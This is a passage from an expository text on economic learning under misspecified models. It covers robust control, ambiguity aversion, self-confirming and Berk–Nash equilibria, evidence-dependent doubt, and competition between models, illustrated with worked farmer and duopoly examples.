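|---|---|---|---|---|
| best for the model | £10 | £30 | basic | £10 |
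| £1 off each coat | £9 | £29 | basic | £9 |
| 2.6% of profit returned | £9.74 | £29.23 | premium | £19.48 |

Taking £1 off both coats doesn't help, because the premium coat is still a penny worse value than the basic one. Returning a share of the profit takes 77p off the premium coat and 26p off the basic one, which more than outweighs the penny. With two coats, the seller could have cut the premium price by a few pence instead, but the rule protects every tie on a long menu without the seller having to know which ones matter.

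To see how large τ should be, let e be the largest possible error in any valuation, as a fraction of the highest profit available on a single sale. A customer may prefer a less profitable item than the seller intended, but only if the errors, at most 2e in total, outweigh the difference in discounts. The profit lost through switching is therefore at most 2e/τ. The discount itself costs at most τ. The sum

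τ + 2e/τ

is smallest when τ = √(2e), and it then equals 2√(2e). The proof uses this step twice, once to compare the best true profit with the best profit in the model and once to compare the model's profit with what the discounted menu really earns. The total loss is therefore at most

4√(2e).

For the coats, e is a penny out of £30, which gives the τ of 2.6% and guarantees that the loss is at most £3.10 per customer. The actual loss is about 51p. The guarantee weakens quickly as the error grows. If valuations may be off by 0.01% of the highest profit, the loss is at most 5.7% of that profit, but if they may be off by 1%, the limit is 57%.

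Madarász and Prat also prove that any rule that adjusts only the prices in the model's best menu can fail unless it gives larger discounts on more profitable items. Their remedy creates a margin like the one that protects a strict equilibrium. The seller can choose a suitable margin because she knows an upper limit on her error.

### Preparing for the worst nearby model

In the 1970s, engineers found that control rules designed for a model assumed to be correct sometimes performed much worse than expected, so they began designing rules that worked well across a range of similar models. This approach is called *robust control*, and Hansen and Sargent adapted it to economics.

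Let q be the reference model, the one a person considers the best available. For each action a, imagine an opponent who replaces q with a less favourable distribution p but pays a penalty for moving away from q. The value of the action is

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a, Y)] + (1/λ) · KL(p ‖ q) },

where u is the payoff and λ measures how much the person fears that the model is wrong. If λ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the opponent leaves q almost unchanged, and V is the ordinary expected payoff. If λ is very large, V is close to the worst payoff that q allows. Solving the minimisation gives

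V(a) = −(1/λ) · log E_q[ e^(−λu(a, Y)) ].

The farmer's familiar crop always earns 3, while her untried crop earns 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Her reference model gives the untried crop a 50% chance of success.

| Concern λ | Success rate the imaginary opponent chooses | Value of the untried crop | Crop she plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | untried |
| 0.1 | 27% | 3.80 | untried |
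| 0.2 | 12% | 2.83 | familiar |
| 1 | less than 0.01% | 0.69 | familiar |

She switches to the familiar crop when λ is about 0.18. The familiar crop's value is 3 in every row because it has only one possible result, so the opponent has nothing to distort.

The definition of V guarantees that if the true distribution is p, the average payoff from an action is at least

V(a) − (1/λ) · KL(p ‖ q).

A more fearful person starts from a lower V, but her guarantee falls more slowly as the truth moves away from the model. Hansen and Sargent illustrate this trade-off with Laurence Ball's 1999 model of monetary policy, in which a central bank tries to keep both inflation and output stable. They compare the rule that is best for the model with two robust rules. The robust rules do worse if the model is exactly right, but better once it is wrong enough in a harmful direction.

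Hansen and Sargent choose λ by asking which alternative models could not be reliably distinguished from the reference model with the available data. This method gives no guidance about an action that nobody has taken, such as zero inflation in the Phillips-curve example.

### Familiar odds

Players usually have more doubt about untried actions than about familiar ones. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (2015), Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as players become more averse to ambiguity.

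They use a criterion in which a person has a belief μ over several hypotheses and dislikes not knowing which is right. If U(a, θ) is the expected payoff of action a under hypothesis θ, the value of the action is

φ⁻¹( E_μ[ φ(U(a, θ)) ] ),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is the ordinary expected payoff. If φ curves downwards, hypotheses under which the action does badly count for more.

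Suppose the farmer thinks the untried crop's success rate is equally likely to be 20% or 50%, so the crop is worth either 2 or 5. A farmer who is neutral about ambiguity values it at 3.5, plants it and eventually learns the true rate of 50%. If φ(u) = −e^(−u), she values it at

−log( (e^(−2) + e^(−5)) / 2 ) ≈ 2.64.

She therefore plants the familiar crop, learns nothing about the other one and loses 2 a year. Her aversion doesn't lower the value of the familiar crop, because she knows exactly what it yields. If she already grew the other crop and had learned its success rate, her aversion wouldn't make her give it up.

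In this example, a neutral farmer could also have stayed with the familiar crop if she had been sure the success rate was 20%. Ambiguity aversion lets a more reasonable belief support the same mistake. With more than two actions, it can also support behaviour that no belief could justify for a neutral player.

Battigalli and colleagues show this with a game in which player 1 can take a safe payoff, say 1.2, or bet at one of two tables on whether player 2 will choose heads or tails. At the low-stakes table, player 1 gets 2 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. At the high-stakes table, she gets 4 or 0. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains.

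A neutral player 1 always goes to the high-stakes table. Whatever probability she gives to heads, she expects to win there at least half the time by betting on the side she thinks likelier, so she expects at least 2. At the low-stakes table she could expect at most 2, and only if she were certain what player 2 would do. In equilibrium player 2 chooses heads half the time there, so if player 1 kept playing at that table, she would learn this and see that she could earn only 1.5 on average.

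Now suppose she dislikes ambiguity and has always played at the low-stakes table, where she knows she earns 1.5. She thinks that player 2 either always chooses heads or always chooses tails at the other table, and considers the two equally likely. Each bet there is worth either 4 or 0. With the same φ as the farmer's, she values each bet at 0.68, so she stays at the low-stakes table.

An extremely averse player, who looks only at the worst case, can also take the safe 1.2 forever. She never sees player 2 choose, so as far as she knows, any bet might always lose and give her 1 at one table and 0 at the other. She then ends up 0.8 worse off than a neutral player.

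The example assumes that player 1 can't hedge by tossing a coin to decide how to bet. If she could, she would average 2 at the high-stakes table whatever player 2 did. The general result also assumes that players observe their own payoffs. They therefore learn the expected payoff of whatever they keep doing, and further aversion can only make the alternatives look worse.

### Doubting the familiar action too

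Ambiguity-averse players still think one of their hypotheses is true. A player who fears misspecification thinks all of them may be false, and even long experience with an action may not remove that doubt. Formenti's master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), shows that with such players the set of equilibria no longer has to grow as they become more averse to uncertainty.

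The farmer in the robust-control table shows how this can happen. Suppose she has grown the previously untried crop long enough to know that it succeeds half the time. If λ is zero, planting it is a self-confirming equilibrium. If λ is 0.2, she values it at only 2.83 and goes back to the familiar crop. Because of her fear, the only equilibrium left is the bad one, in which she plants the familiar crop.

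Formenti also finds that a Nash equilibrium in which players choose at random need not be self-confirming when they fear misspecification. In such an equilibrium, a player must be indifferent between the actions she mixes. Suppose one action always yields a payoff of 5 and the other yields 10 or 0 with equal probability. Any fear of misspecification lowers the value of the risky action but not the safe one, so she is no longer willing to mix. Ambiguity aversion alone would not have this effect, because she has learned the odds of each payoff.

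He therefore defines a *robust Nash equilibrium*, in which every action players use remains optimal when they start from the correct reference model but fear departures from it. Under a continuity condition, such an equilibrium exists, and it is also self-confirming in his sense. Better feedback still shrinks the set of self-confirming outcomes. Battigalli and colleagues' result holds again if players observe their own payoffs and their doubts are consistent with what they have observed.

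### Doubt that depends on the evidence

A person could let her concern rise when her model predicts badly and fall when it predicts well. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani 2025) studies someone who updates her beliefs about her hypotheses in the usual way, applies the robust-control criterion to each hypothesis and averages the results. Her λ depends on how much better a distribution outside her model could have explained the data.

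Suppose the untried crop succeeds 20% of the time, so it is worth 2, but the farmer considers only 35% and 50% possible. If she trusts her model completely, she settles on 35%, values the crop at 3.5 and plants it every year. She earns 2 a year when she could have earned 3.

For each year that she plants the untried crop, her best hypothesis falls short of the truth by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.054. In years when she plants the familiar crop, the divergence is zero. Let M be the average over all years, and consider a simple rule of the kind that Lanzani recommends:

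λ = M / c,

where c is a small number that she chooses. The robust-control guarantee limits her losses. She plants the untried crop only when its value to her is at least 3, so in those years she loses at most 0.054/λ on average, compared with the familiar crop. If she plants it in a share f of years, then M = 0.054f, and her average loss over all years is at most

f × 0.054 / λ = f × 0.054c / (0.054f) = c.

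With c = 0.1, she plants the untried crop in about 9% of years and averages 2.91. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones. In the last column, the true success rate is 50%, so her model contains the truth.

| Concern about misspecification | Long-run payoff if the true rate is 20% | Long-run payoff if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 5 |
| fixed at λ = 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| λ = M/c, with c = 0.1 | 2.91 | 5 |

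If she isn't concerned that her model may be wrong, she has no protection when it is, but a fixed level of concern makes her turn down the better crop even when the model is right. Lanzani proves that she can have both a safe minimum payoff when the model is wrong and no regret when it is right only if she adjusts her concern in proportion to a statistical test of the model.

People may also judge their models too leniently or too strictly. If they dismiss persistent failures as bad luck, any behaviour they settle into is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as it would be if they had no doubts. If they treat ordinary bad luck as proof that the model is wrong, they end up preparing for the worst outcome they consider possible.

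The farmer who adjusts her concern never settles on one crop. While she grows the familiar crop, her model predicts every harvest, so M falls and she regains confidence. Eventually she plants the other crop again, its harvests disappoint her, and M rises until she gives it up. Lanzani uses this mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. When policy is cautious, the central bank's model explains the results well, so the bank tries a more aggressive policy. Its model can't explain the results of that policy, and the bank returns to caution. In Sargent's account of inflation, by contrast, the government never doubts its model and changes policy only because its estimates change.

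Tax surveys fit the idea that people partly discount their own models. In a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, about 40% of people held beliefs that simplified the tax schedule to a straight line, but 20% fewer acted on that simplification. Lanzani's theory predicts such a gap, because in it people rely less on a simple model that fits badly.

This kind of doubt doesn't free people from self-confirming traps. If the farmer thinks the untried crop succeeds 20% or 25% of the time, she plants the familiar one. Her model predicts the familiar crop's harvests perfectly, so M stays at zero and she has no reason for concern, even though the untried crop would earn 5. Lanzani proves that when a person's model contains the truth, her behaviour converges to a self-confirming equilibrium, which may be a bad one. The safety guarantee still holds, but it ensures only the 3 she already gets.

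### When a better model is available

People can also keep an alternative model in mind and adopt it if it predicts better. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) studies a person who acts on one model but compares it with others using the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of everything observed so far under a competing model divided by its probability under the current one. The person switches to the competing model when this ratio exceeds some threshold above 1.

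Suppose the threshold is 20, the untried crop succeeds half the time and the competitor is the correct model. If the farmer plants the untried crop and her best hypothesis puts its success rate at 35%, each harvest adds about 0.047 on average to the logarithm of the ratio, and she switches to the correct model after about 64 harvests. She would eventually switch even to a competitor that puts the rate at 36%, but only after more than 470 harvests.

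If she plants the familiar crop because she thinks the untried one succeeds 20% or 25% of the time, both models predict that she will earn 3, so the ratio stays at 1 and she never switches.

Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against any competing model, including the true one, if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which a person who never questioned the model could settle permanently. If it has no such equilibrium, some competing model will replace it. The overconfident man who blames his teammate is in such an equilibrium. He already predicts the team's average output correctly, so a correct view of his own ability can't improve that prediction and need not replace his false one.

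A wrong model that has a self-confirming equilibrium can still be replaced if learners keep leaving that equilibrium. In an example from Ba (2025), *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"*, a person with three hypotheses chooses between two actions. The middle hypothesis predicts the results of the first action exactly, but under it the two actions are equally good. The other two hypotheses fit those results equally badly, so the odds between them drift at random. Whenever the odds favour one of these two, the person prefers the second action. None of her hypotheses predicts that action's results correctly, so a better model can then replace hers.

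Whether a wrong model survives also depends on how firmly a person believes the part of it that is right. Suppose one of her hypotheses predicts the results of her current action exactly, and she initially gave it probability w. As long as she keeps taking that action, the likelihood of the data under the correct model can never be more than 1/w times the likelihood under hers. If she switches only when this ratio exceeds 20, a w above 5% is enough to prevent a switch.

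A correct model can lose for the same reason if it spreads its initial probability over many possibilities. If it puts only 1% on hypotheses that fit the data exactly, and a simple wrong model puts 90% on such a hypothesis, the long-run ratio is 90 to 1 in favour of the wrong model. According to *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version of Ba's paper, simple wrong models held with firm initial beliefs can survive more competition than complex correct ones.

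A more aggressive test isn't necessarily better. A person could compare models using only the best-fitting hypothesis in each, however unlikely she first thought it was. But Ba's appendix shows that if competitors can be flexible enough, one of them can always displace her current model, whether or not that model is correct, because it can fit chance patterns in the data.

A person who considers only small changes to her model can also keep a wrong one. If the changes can take any form, some small change will always improve a model that fits imperfectly, for example by mixing in a little of the true model. But she may consider only models of the same type as her own. In one of Ba's examples, an investor underestimates risk and adjusts her model only to match average returns. Her model gets the average right, so no other model of the same type does better, and she continues to underestimate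 the risk.

### Competition by results

Models can also compete through their users' payoffs. Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which misspecifications persist?* studies a population in a Berk–Nash equilibrium where a few people start to consider additional hypotheses. As Ba describes it, a model spreads if it leads to actions that perform better, whether or not it fits the data better.

The two kinds of competition can have opposite results. The table shows what happens to two of the farmer's false models when they compete with the correct one and the true success rate is 50%.

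| Rates she considers possible | Crop she plants | If models compete on fit | If models compete on payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 25% | familiar | the false model can last forever | it loses ground once others plant the untried crop and earn 5 |
| 20%, 35% | untried | the correct model replaces it | it survives, because both models lead to the same crop |

Payoffs therefore remove false beliefs that reduce earnings, provided somebody tries the alternative, but not harmless ones. If the few people who consider a 50% rate possible still think it unlikely, they also keep planting the familiar crop and earn no more than anyone else, so their model doesn't spread.

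In games, a false belief can raise a person's payoff by changing what others do. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober study this possibility in *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025). A standard model of two competing firms illustrates it. Suppose the firms have no production costs, produce x₁ and x₂ and sell at a price of

12 − x₁ − x₂.

If both firms understand the market, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose firm 1 thinks each extra unit lowers the price by only half as much as it really does. It estimates the intercept of its demand equation from the prices it sees, and settles on 7.5 − ½(x₁ + x₂). Its best choice is then to produce 6, and firm 2's best response is to produce 3. The price is 3, as firm 1 expects, and firm 1's mistake has raised its profit to 18 because firm 2 has cut production.

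| Firm's model | Profit against a rival with a correct model | Profit against a rival with the false model |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 16 | 9 |
| false | 18 | 11.52 |

A firm earns more with the false model, whether its rival's model is false or correct. If firms with higher profits multiply, the false model spreads until every firm holds it, and each then earns 11.52 instead of 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which holding the false model corresponds to defecting. If a single firm then corrected its model, its profit would fall to 9.
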